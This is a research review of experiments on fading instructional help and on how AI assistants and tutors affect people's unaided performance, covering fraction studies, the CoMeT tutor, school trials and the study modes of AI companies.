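Most experiments so far compare ways of fading with each other or with practice that starts without worked steps. To find out whether fading prevents dependence, researchers need to compare it with help that stays in place, then take the help away from everyone.

In 2006, Katherine McNeill and colleagues tested fading support with 331 seventh-graders in an eight-week chemistry unit. The students wrote scientific explanations, each with a claim, evidence, and reasoning that connected the two. Their workbooks contained written prompts for these parts. One group received detailed prompts for every investigation, while the other group's prompts became less detailed over time. Both groups improved, but the students whose prompts had faded gave better reasoning on test questions without prompts.

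This result is encouraging for AI assistants because writing an explanation is more open-ended than finding an angle. The fading was also very simple. Printed workbook prompts can break a task into steps, which *Fading distributed scaffolds* calls "structuring", but they can't respond to what a particular student writes.

The wider literature doesn't show a clear advantage for fading. Brian Belland's group combined studies of computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and its conclusions about fading changed as it added studies. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) covered 35 studies and found that adjusting help to performance worked better than fading it on a fixed schedule. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015) found larger effects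 in studies with no fading than in those with fixed fading, and advised designers to avoid fixed fading.

The full analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), covered 144 experimental studies. On average, scaffolding improved results by 0.46 standard deviations. The benefit was about the same whether the scaffolding changed over time or stayed constant, and the rule used to decide the changes made little difference.

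This result seriously challenges the claim that scaffolding has to fade to work. The studies also involved problems without a single set path, which are closer to what people bring to an AI assistant than geometry exercises are. But the comparison is between studies, so those with fading may have differed from the others in subject, students or quality of design. Averaging good and poor fading rules together could also hide the benefit of the good ones. The McNeill experiment avoids the first problem because it compared the two treatments within one unit, though it is only one experiment.

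An important test also found no advantage for contingent instruction. In an experiment David Wood and colleagues published in 1978, children who received contingent instruction did best at a construction task. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, having registered their plan in advance. They randomly assigned each child to demonstration, spoken instruction, alternation between the two, or contingent instruction. When the children then worked alone, those who had received contingent instruction did no better than the rest. According to Hendrick, the statistical analysis strongly favoured there being no effect.

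The tutors applied their assigned method correctly 69% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the original study, so poor tutoring doesn't explain the different result. The replication means that adjusting help moment by moment isn't reliably better, even when a trained person does it. It doesn't contradict the circuit experiment, which involved teenagers, a computer and a longer series of problems.

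### Physical skills and the racing coach

According to the guidance hypothesis, which comes from research on movement, feedback after every attempt steers learners towards the right movement, but they come to rely on it and don't learn to detect their own errors. Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt tested this in 1990 by teaching people a precise lever movement. One group got feedback after every attempt, while the other got it after half of their attempts overall, often at first and then less and less. The two groups performed similarly during practice, but the group with faded feedback did better a day later, when neither group got feedback.

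In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested fading with stronger help. Participants drove a simulated race car with a real steering wheel, while an automated driver controlled the speed and could turn the wheel. The assistance level ran from 100 to 0. At 100, the automated driver was designed to cancel the participant's steering and drive by itself. At 60, it could still complete the lap if the participant didn't interfere much. Below 35, it could no longer steer the car reliably, and at 0 the participant steered alone.

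After each lap, the driver got a score out of 100 for speed, staying on the track and finishing. The program then calculated a change in assistance from the gap between the score and a pass mark of 90:

- if the score was 90 or more, change = 1.5 × (90 − score), with a maximum drop of 15
- if the score was below 90, change = 0.8 × (90 − score), with a maximum rise of 25

A score of 96 would therefore reduce assistance by 9 points, and a score of 70 would raise it by 16. The program blended the result with a planned downward curve and kept it between upper and lower limits that fell over time. After lap 12, for example, assistance had to be between 35 and about 71, however well or badly the person had driven. After lap 20, it could be no higher than about 13. The last two of the 25 training laps had no assistance.

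The coach therefore adjusted its help to the driver's performance only within limits. A driver who kept failing would get more help than one who kept succeeding, but would still lose all of it by the end.

The researchers divided 48 people into three equal groups, and everyone drove eight laps without assistance before training and eight more after a ten-minute break. The average scores were:

| Assistance in training | Unaided, before | End of training | Unaided, after | Gain |
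|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | About 70 | 68 | 25 |
| Full | 39 | About 95 | 63 | 24 |
| Fading | 50 | About 85 | 87 | 37 |

The group with full assistance did best in training but worst without help. Its average fell by more than 30 points when the assistance was removed, while the fading group's average hardly changed. The fading group also completed every lap of the final test, was much more consistent, and scored significantly higher than both other groups. It had started with the highest average, though not significantly so, but it also gained about 12 points more than the others.

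People who had full assistance and people who practised alone gained almost the same amount. But full assistance is a weak comparison, because people who get little chance to steer can't be expected to learn much about steering. The study also can't separate the effect of responding to scores from the effect of the planned decline, because no group had the same decline without the adjustments. And ten minutes is too short a delay to show lasting learning, so Shen and colleagues call what they measured short-term retention.

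### What carries over to an open-ended assistant

The racing experiment most closely resembles the case of an assistant that writes the analyst's whole query every Monday. In both, the system does the work, the result looks good, and the person contributes little. The analyst would probably learn more if she had to write increasing amounts of the query herself. How much more is much harder to predict, because her work differs from these experiments in several ways.

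The experimental tasks came with either predefined steps or a definition of a good score. The circuit tutor's steps put total current before total resistance, and the racing coach could compare each lap with one by an expert automated driver. An assistant could do something similar for the Monday query, which has a known answer and a familiar structure. But if the analyst asks why sales fell in the north, there may be several defensible approaches and no obvious next step to leave blank for the analyst to fill in.

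The practice was also packed into short periods, with students solving eight circuit problems in 20 minutes and drivers completing 25 training laps in one session. The analyst writes one such query a week and has time to forget in between, so removing a step after one success might be too fast for her. The classroom geometry study is a better guide to this kind of work because it had three weeks of lessons and a test three weeks later, but its results were weaker than the laboratory results.

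Perhaps the biggest difference is that the participants had come to learn, or at least to take part in training. The drivers couldn't turn the assistance back up when they scored badly, whereas the analyst can insist on the full query or paste the question into another assistant. These experiments estimate what fading does for people who go along with it, but provide little evidence of how many users would.

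Research on AI coaches hasn't yet filled this gap. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, for instance, describes a nine-week study of an AI coach for second-language writers. The study compares kinds of prompts and tests the writers after the coaching, but does not vary how quickly the help fades.

Fading also made learners perform worse during training than they would have with full assistance, by about ten points at the end of the racing sessions. This does no harm on a simulator, but the analyst would be practising on reports that other people use, so weaker work could affect them.

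## What happens to people's own performance when AI help is taken away?

People who have just worked with an AI assistant often do worse once it is taken away than people who never had it. The difference is modest in the better-controlled experiments, and in some studies people who had AI help did as well or better on their own. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the assistant gave answers or hints, and on how much of the work people did themselves.

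To measure this, researchers have to test people after the help is removed and compare them with a group that practised without it, because most people improve with practice.

### GPT-5 disappears from the sidebar

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on 1,222 American adults in total, all recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems for a flat fee. Everyone could skip a problem, and anyone who got one wrong saw the correct solution.

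For the first 12 problems, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and they did the last three problems alone. They had been told that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. The control group did all 15 without help. The second and third experiments used the same design, but the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

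These are the results for the final three problems, after the AI had gone:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment has the largest gap in solve rates, but it has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, along with a few who failed an attention check. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still solve enough practice problems by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls (26%) and only 6 of the 191 people with AI (3%). The control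 group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept similar people.

The exclusions could matter a great deal. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the last three problems, both original groups would have averaged about 0.55, and there would be no gap. That is the extreme case, but the excluded people had solved at most two of 12 practice problems, so they would probably not have done well on the last three either.

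Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed the second experiment to remove it. All 667 participants first solved three easy problems alone, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The study lost about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it when they removed the AI. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations. The smaller gap was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), and it is the better estimate of how the AI affected people's performance on fraction problems in a session of about 15 minutes.

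The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker. In the second experiment, the skip rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). The first experiment found a significant difference, but its exclusions were lopsided. The best support comes from the reading experiment, where the AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group skipped 1%. These skips include any answer given in under five seconds, which is too fast for anyone to have read the text.

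Skipped problems also count as wrong answers, so the two measures overlap. In the second experiment, up to half of the six-point gap could come from problems people never tried.

These results don't show that people lost a skill they had at the start. The control group had practised on 11 or 12 problems, while many people in the AI group had mostly watched the assistant do them. One of the three final fraction problems was also a repeat of a practice problem, which favoured anyone who had worked it out the first time. Missing practice still counts as dependence, but it is less alarming than losing an existing ability.

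Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. An assistant that finishes a task in seconds may change how long people expect the task to take, so working alone feels slow. And people who rarely work alone may never find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation. Participants may also have been annoyed to lose a tool halfway through a job that paid the same whatever they did. The analyst would have a stronger reason to keep trying during an outage, because her report is still due.

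### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant, and later scores differed sharply with the reply:

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
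| Not used | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Control group (no AI available) | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude that asking for answers caused the harm or that asking for hints would have prevented it. The last two rows suggest how much this self-selection can affect the results. People who ignored the AI solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than the control group, although both groups had practised alone. This is probably because people who turn down answers tend to be better at fractions, or more interested in them, than the average participant.

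The same sorting could account for some or all of the gap between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems measure ability crudely, and willingness to struggle with a hard problem even more crudely. Liu and colleagues say the gap is not necessarily causal. To find out what hints do, researchers have to randomly assign who gets them, or at least randomly assign who gets an intervention that changes how people use the AI.

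### Changing how people use the assistant

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, took the second route in a preregistered experiment with 704 people, again on fractions. Their assistant offered guidance on how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if the person explicitly asked. The researchers tested two additions, separately and together, and included a control group with no AI.

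One addition was metacognitive feedback, which is meant to help people judge their own thinking. Between practice problems, the person saw a message describing how much help she had requested so far and what that implied for her skills, with a prompt to reflect on her understanding in the problems to come. The other addition was a reward of 10 points for a correct answer if she had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if she had used an intermediate result, and 1 if she had asked for the full answer.

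The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47). Someone who would otherwise have asked on half of the problems would ask on about a third. It also multiplied the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test by 1.51, which would raise a 60% chance to about 69%. The feedback was assigned at random, so the sorting problem does not arise here. Some of the benefit may have come from the prompt to reflect rather than from the drop in requests, but either way the message helped without the assistant withholding anything.

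Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points given to learners changed either outcome. An independence reward goes to the assistant instead.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* describes an experiment that used point deductions instead of messages. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people puzzles that involved ordering six objects using five logical clues. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 from the one point earned for solving a puzzle. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right. The analysis covered 124 people.

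From the first solo phase to the last, the number of objects people correctly placed per minute rose by 1.95 with no AI, by 1.66 with expensive help, and by 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if easy help displaces practice. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between cheap help and no help passes only a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10% level). A conventional two-sided test would give p of about 0.2. In the last phase all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

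Another finding from Wu and colleagues may be more useful for designing a fading rule. They used each person's performance in the middle phase to predict how that person would do alone afterwards. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and slightly too low for people who hadn't. An assistant that judged the analyst by the reports they produced together would also overestimate how well the analyst could work alone, and would withdraw its help too early.

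After controlling for initial ability and independent effort, the researchers found no association between the number of requests and how much people improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before first asking for help tended to improve more. This again compares people who chose to behave differently, but the results suggest that counting how often the analyst asks for a query would be a poor way to judge whether she is learning.

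Programming is closer to the analyst's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied programmers learning a new software library. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, AI assistance can weaken people's understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, though some ways of using the AI kept people thinking and preserved what they learned. The analyst would need to read and debug code if a reorganised table made her old query count some customers twice. Liu and colleagues count the study among those with small samples. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies, which found that generative AI makes people more productive while they have it but has no significant effect on learning.

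### Answers and hints at school

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned the form of help students received, which the second fraction experiment could not do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the design. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey took part in mathematics practice sessions. One group had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second had GPT Tutor, which included teacher input and was designed to guide students with hints instead of giving answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

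According to KVIA's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, a republished Hechinger Report article, students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but then scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Both figures are relative, so if the students without ChatGPT had averaged 50 on both, those with it would have averaged 74 in practice and about 42 on the test. Maier and colleagues note that the students did not recognise the decline. The students therefore could not have been relied on to ask for less help.

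Maier and colleagues later wrote that the guardrails prevented the loss, while Liu and colleagues wrote that they partly mitigated it. Either way, the version that gave hints did less harm than the one that gave answers. Because students were randomly assigned to the versions, this is much better evidence for hints than the self-reports in the fraction experiment. The success was limited, though, since neither team reports that the hints raised test scores above those of students with a textbook. GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input as well as the hints, and the trial can't separate their effects.

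### Two AI tutors with opposite results

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies from October 2026 whose findings on AI tutors seem at first to conflict. Jing Liu, an education researcher at the University of Maryland (not the Liu of the fraction experiments), led both.

The first study followed 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, for a school year. Their teachers could assign problems on Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor that gives step-by-step help by text, voice and a virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a standardised test at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. About half of the students solved that many, an unusually high share for educational software. But the study did not randomly assign students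 to heavy or light use. As Barshay points out, the regular users may have been more motivated and might have scored higher even without Goblins.

The second was a randomised trial at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half the instructors added an AI study assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to their course websites in autumn 2025. It drew on materials the instructors chose. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues report that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when they compared sections of the same course. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, but the evidence for it was weaker. Recorded participation in online activities such as discussions, quizzes and assignments fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

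These are very large effects for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper's figures: about 15% of the students with access used the assistant at least once, and about 40% of those had only one session. A few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly explain the whole drop in grades. For the users alone to account for it, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

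Bartanen concludes that the result lacks face validity, and that any real effect must have come from something other than students' use of the tool. For example, adding the tool might have changed how instructors ran their courses. The result could also reflect chance differences between instructors, since there were only 15 in each group. The university's provost, who commissioned and co-wrote the study, told Inside Higher Ed, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

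The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. The assistant had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but it gave answers directly by default, and only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode on. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of independent performance, because students can do coursework with other AI tools.

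So the two results don't really conflict, because one may reflect which students chose to practise, and the tool being tested can't explain the other. Several other trials are better evidence of how AI help affects education, and their results are mixed.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly varied access to an AI tutor among 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for doing well. Some had only the textbook material, some could use the tutor throughout, and some could use it only after a period of reading alone. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and unrestricted access worked significantly better than restricted access. This counts against the view that an assistant should always make people try first, but it is consistent with the assistance dilemma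 if the material was new to the students.

Designing a tutor to withhold answers doesn't guarantee large gains either. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy. The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach students rather than give them answers. The trial found gains of about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI. One explanation is that nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but they seldom used it and rarely discussed mathematics with it when they did.

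In an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*) varied whether the practice software included AI help and whether students had to show mastery before moving on. Combining AI help with the mastery requirement gave the most encouraging results on a test a week later, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on the first exercise the students had practised. UMass Amherst reports a much smaller comparison of two sections of an economics course, with 29 and 28 students. Students in the section that used AI with structured guidance were more engaged and more confident, but there was no measurable effect on exam scores. A study that small could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

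### Short follow-ups and fixed help

Most of this evidence covers very short periods. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and Wu and colleagues after a short break. A longer delay could change the results, since in earlier research on practice, some of the reversals between guided and unguided learners appeared only after days or weeks. It is unknown whether the damage from 15 minutes with GPT-5 would last until the next morning, or would grow over a year of weekly use.

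Reviews of research in schools describe the same limitation. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence, many of them on adults or on brief, artificial tasks. It describes the effects on unaided performance as mixed. By November, an update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) had raised the count to 52, including five studies of students in American schools.

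The best-known evidence from a longer period is a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists, cited by both Liu and colleagues and Maier and colleagues. After months of using AI during colonoscopies, these doctors found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before. Because they were already experts, the result hints that they lost a skill rather than failed to gain one. But the study was observational, so another change over those months could explain the result.

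The experiments also leave open whether reducing help gradually would have prepared people better. Bastani and colleagues' answer-giving and hint-giving versions each gave the same kind of help throughout, and each price in the puzzle experiment stayed the same. The help then stopped all at once, as it did for the full-assistance group in the racing experiment. The results are still good evidence about the risk of relying on full answers until they are withdrawn.

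An assistant that fades its help also gives less help in total than one that always supplies the answer. If an analyst learned more from the fading assistant, the reason might be the gradual withdrawal, or it might be that she wrote more of the queries herself, in which case constant hints might have helped her as much. Some newer tutors raise and lower their help during a conversation, but to show that the fading itself matters, researchers would have to compare them with a tutor that gives hints throughout.

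## Can a language model fade its help in conversation?

A language model can raise and lower its help during a conversation. In one trial, a tutor that did this frustrated people less than one that only asked questions, but the researchers did not test what people could do alone afterwards. AI companies' study modes mostly hold back answers, with no stated rule for reducing help as the user improves. Users can bypass these modes fairly easily.

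### Decision points and a ladder that resets

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*. They built a programming tutor called CoMeT. The learner works in a browser with a chat window, a sketchpad for plans, and a code editor that stays locked until she submits a plan. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes the tutor's messages. Hou and colleagues knew of only one earlier language-model tutor that both raised and lowered its help within a conversation.

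CoMeT's designers distinguish how much of the work a tutor does from how much the learner must decide before the tutor does it. A tutor that refuses to write code leaves all the decisions and typing to the learner. The designers wanted to keep the learner's role in the decisions roughly constant while varying how much of the remaining work the tutor does. The tutor may write a whole program, but it first asks the learner about the decisions that the program depends on.

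The researchers listed these decision points by hand for each task. One task is a bus fare calculator, where travel "before 9am" costs extra and a stored-value card takes 20 cents off. The learner has to decide whether the extra charge applies at exactly 9:00, whether to apply the discount before or after the extra charge, and whether a fare can fall below zero. For the analyst's Monday query, the decision points might include whether a cancelled order counts as a first order, and which region to use for a customer who has moved.

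When the learner is stuck on a decision, CoMeT goes through a ladder of three asks and a concession:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer lies.
2. It asks again, with a specific hint.
3. It works through a similar decision in a smaller problem, and asks the learner to apply the idea to her own.
4. If she still can't decide, it makes that one decision for her, explains why, and carries on.

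(The published prompts don't all match this description, and some concede after two asks.)

If r is the current level, the rule for moving between levels is:

- if the learner resolved the difficulty, r goes back to 1
- if CoMeT gave help and she didn't resolve it, r goes up by 1
- otherwise r stays the same, for instance when she asks a simple question that CoMeT can just answer

Hou and colleagues call the first case take-up. Wood and Wood's algebra program reduced its help by one level after a success, but CoMeT returns directly to its lightest help.

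An exchange based on the tutor's instructions might start with a learner asking CoMeT to write the fare program. CoMeT asks what happens at exactly 9:00 and points her to the words "before 9am". She tells it to just write the program. It asks whether 9:00 is before 9, and she says she isn't sure. CoMeT then describes a shop with free delivery on orders above $50, where a customer with a $50 order still pays for delivery because "above" excludes $50. It asks what that means for her rule.

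If she answers that 9:00 must be off-peak, CoMeT accepts this and starts the next decision at the lightest level. If she still can't answer, it tells her that it is treating 9:00 as off-peak and why, then builds the program that way.

Recognising take-up is the hard part. QUADRATIC could check whether a pupil had made a correct algebraic move, but a learner in a chat may paste in a program, write "it's fine", or change the subject. CoMeT first looks for wording that the researchers associated with each decision. If that is inconclusive, it prompts the language model for a one-word judgement. If that is also unclear, it counts any sufficiently long message as take-up.

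### Three tutors, 131 people

In the trial, 131 adults each completed three short Python tasks, with a different tutor for each task. About a fifth had never used Python. One tutor was an unrestricted assistant, which built whatever people asked for and made any open decisions itself. Another only asked questions, and the third was CoMeT. As a fallback, the question-only tutor and CoMeT both gave real help if a learner said she was giving up or had gone too many rounds without progress. All three tutors used the same language model, and the researchers balanced the order in which people used them.

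| | Unrestricted assistant | Question-only tutor | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard people had to think (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| How hard they had to think about the approach (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions where the learner asked the tutor to build | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Sessions where the tutor put its own work in the learner's workspace | 24% | 9% | 48% |
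| Sessions where the tutor gave up the full answer | 60% | 16% | 6% |

People reported thinking about as hard with CoMeT as with the question-only tutor, and harder than with the unrestricted assistant. They found CoMeT less frustrating than the question-only tutor and more frustrating than the unrestricted assistant, and both differences were statistically significant. But when asked at the end which tutor had frustrated them most, 40 people named CoMeT and 40 named the question-only tutor, so CoMeT's advantage on frustration is modest.

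CoMeT gave the full answer in about 1 in 16 sessions, compared with 1 in 6 for the question-only tutor and 3 in 5 for the unrestricted assistant. But people using CoMeT did not necessarily write their own programs, since it wrote more code per session than the unrestricted assistant (25 lines against 15) and about as many complete programs in the chat (0.89 per session against 0.84).

The two facts are compatible because Hou and colleagues counted different events for different tutors. For the unrestricted assistant, any complete program counted as giving the full answer. For the other two, only opening the safety net counted. A program CoMeT wrote after the learner had settled the decisions, or after it had conceded one of them, did not count. The figures for those two tutors therefore show only how often people avoided the questions altogether, not how often they received a complete program.

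The workspace figures also need careful interpretation, because the unrestricted assistant must often have left its code in the chat. It produced a complete program in 60% of sessions but put work in the learner's workspace in only 24%.

With a tutor like CoMeT, the analyst would practise deciding what to count and noticing where a request is ambiguous, but she might get very little practice at writing the query. That could suit her if she needs to catch the double-counting, but not if she needs to write queries during an outage.

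The trial did not test how people performed without a tutor, either that day or later. The closest measure was people's own rating of whether they could write the program again on their own. Ratings were slightly higher for CoMeT (3.33, against 3.13 and 3.15), but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and people are poor judges of what they have learned. The analysis also left out 31 of the 162 people who started, nearly all because they didn't finish the three tasks, so it can't show whether one of the tutors made people more likely to quit.

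Hou and colleagues propose running CoMeT throughout a course, followed by a delayed test without it and a transfer task.

### When is it safe to reduce help?

Hou and colleagues counted an episode of fading each time CoMeT returned to its lightest level of help. This happened 551 times in 106 sessions, or about five times per session. They classified 515 of these episodes by what the learner had just written. They then checked whether CoMeT later had to make any of the decisions still open, which would suggest it had reduced its help too soon.

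The learner answered the tutor's question in only 282 of the 515 episodes. In the others, she often pasted in a revised plan or program.

| What the learner had just done | Decisions still open | Share CoMeT later made for her |
|---|---|---|
| Explained her decision | 669 | 30% |
| Pasted a plan or program | 332 | 26% |
| Said she was fine | 49 | 20% |
| Asked the tutor to build it | 86 | 34% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 20 | 65% |
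| Wrote about the interface | 51 | 55% |

CoMeT was no less likely to go on to make the open decisions itself after a full explanation than after a pasted program or a bare "it's fine". Whether the message addressed the decision that the tutor had asked about seemed to matter more. Excluding remarks about the interface, CoMeT later made 40% of the open decisions after messages that didn't address that decision, and 29% after messages that did. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 2 to 22 percentage points, so the effect could be large or quite small.

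For example, suppose an assistant asks the analyst whether cancelled orders count, and she replies with a paragraph about date formats. The reply is long and shows knowledge, so CoMeT's length rule might treat it as take-up. On this evidence, the assistant should keep its help at the same level and ask about cancelled orders again.

The 65% figure is 13 of only 20 decisions. The test of success is also lenient, because it only requires that CoMeT didn't make the decision later. A learner who says "it's fine" may be about to finish the task, which gives CoMeT little chance to step in again, whether or not she understood.

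The lightest help was often enough. About three in five of the rounds of help that learners took up were at the first ask, where CoMeT had only named the decision and pointed to the answer. Take-up fell from 37% after the first ask to 22% after the third, but this doesn't show that the worked comparison at the third ask is worse help, because only learners who were still stuck got that far.

### Resetting within a task and fading over months

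What Hou and colleagues call fading is closer to contingency, in van de Pol's terms. CoMeT's help increases and decreases within a task but doesn't decrease from week to week, so on the analyst's twentieth Monday, the ladder would start where it did on her first.

Her requests might change, however. If she wrote that cancelled orders don't count and that customers belong to their current region, a tutor like CoMeT would have nothing left to ask and would write the query immediately. As she got better at specifying what she wanted, she would get it with less effort, but the tutor would still write the whole query. To fade its help over months, the tutor would need to remember which skills she had shown on earlier Mondays and leave her more of the writing as those skills grew.

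*LearnAdapt Praxis* (Kadir, 2026) describes a simpler approach, withdrawing help at one fixed point. Praxis is a web application for adults learning to plan AI services at work. The learner first writes an answer to a workplace problem, and the program locks her answer. She then studies course material, drafts a specification with hints from an AI coach, and records how she tested it. Finally, she works on a new scenario without the coach. During this transfer stage, the server blocks coaching requests, hides her earlier work and stops her exporting it. Coaching, her earlier work and the export option return once she submits an answer.

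Every learner loses the coach at the same stage, however well they have done. Kadir says this is not adaptive fading, because the program doesn't estimate what the learner can do. But unlike CoMeT, the program does set aside time for the learner to work without the coach.

Kadir tested the software with 120 scripted run-throughs and no human learners. The server blocked all 120 attempts to use the coach during the transfer stage. This shows that the lock works, but not that anyone learns more. The lock covers only Praxis. The learner has to declare that the work is hers, but the program can't tell whether she had another chatbot open.

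### The companies' study modes

Anthropic announced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025. *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives examples such as asking a student how she would approach a problem, or what evidence supports her conclusion. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that July. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), it uses guiding questions, hints and quizzes instead of giving the answer outright. Google's Guided Learning mode for Gemini, launched in August, also relies on questions and step-by-step explanations.

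Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement describes reducing help as the user improves. Study mode comes closer because it uses questions and its memory of earlier chats to fit lessons to the user's level, so an improving student might get less help. But OpenAI built the mode with written instructions to the model, and warned that its behaviour could be inconsistent between conversations. At launch, the company was still exploring progress tracking across conversations, which fading over months would require. OpenAI's later help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, again describes questions, step-by-step explanations and checks of understanding.

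Some research tools have the same gap. In *Learning, Not Just Coding*, Sapoglu and Mohamed (2026) describe a programming assistant with three modes: asking questions, giving limited hints, and explaining step by step. These modes could serve as levels of help, but the assistant has no rule for moving between them as the learner improves. The researchers leave that rule to future work and have so far tried the assistant only on scripted requests.

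Some evidence suggests that study mode can help students learn, but that evidence doesn't bear on fading. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning* describes OpenAI's randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Students with one of two versions of study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students using ordinary online resources without AI. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* reports no such gain in neuroscience.

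The control group had no AI at all, so the comparison can't show whether holding back answers was better than giving them.

OpenAI has also developed measures for tracking how students learn with AI over time. The company said in *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* that a randomised trial to validate them was under way. In March 2026, Axios noted in *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* that no long-term results had yet been published. Anthropic's announcement reports no test of learning mode.

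### Getting round the tutor

The simplest way to get an answer from a tutor that withholds it is to claim to have given up. Students triggered the question-only tutor's safety net in 21 of 131 sessions, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their records whether those students had really given up or were pretending. Students triggered CoMeT's safety net less often, which the researchers attribute to the ladder, because answering a question is easier than saying you have given up.

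But learners using CoMeT can get around this another way. If a learner answers "not sure" all three times she is asked, CoMeT makes the decision for her, and this doesn't count as giving away the full answer. This is like clicking through a hint ladder to the last hint, but slower.

Hou and colleagues also cite a finding that half of 885 students turned off a tutor's guardrails when they had the chance, as evidence that learners leave when a tutor only asks questions. The figure is accurate, but the students' instructors had told them they were welcome to turn the guardrails off. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), the source of the figure, studied students doing three programming exercises for a university course with a chatbot that explained concepts but would not write code. A "See Solution" button removed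 that restriction. Half the students pressed it at least once, and 14% pressed it in all three exercises.

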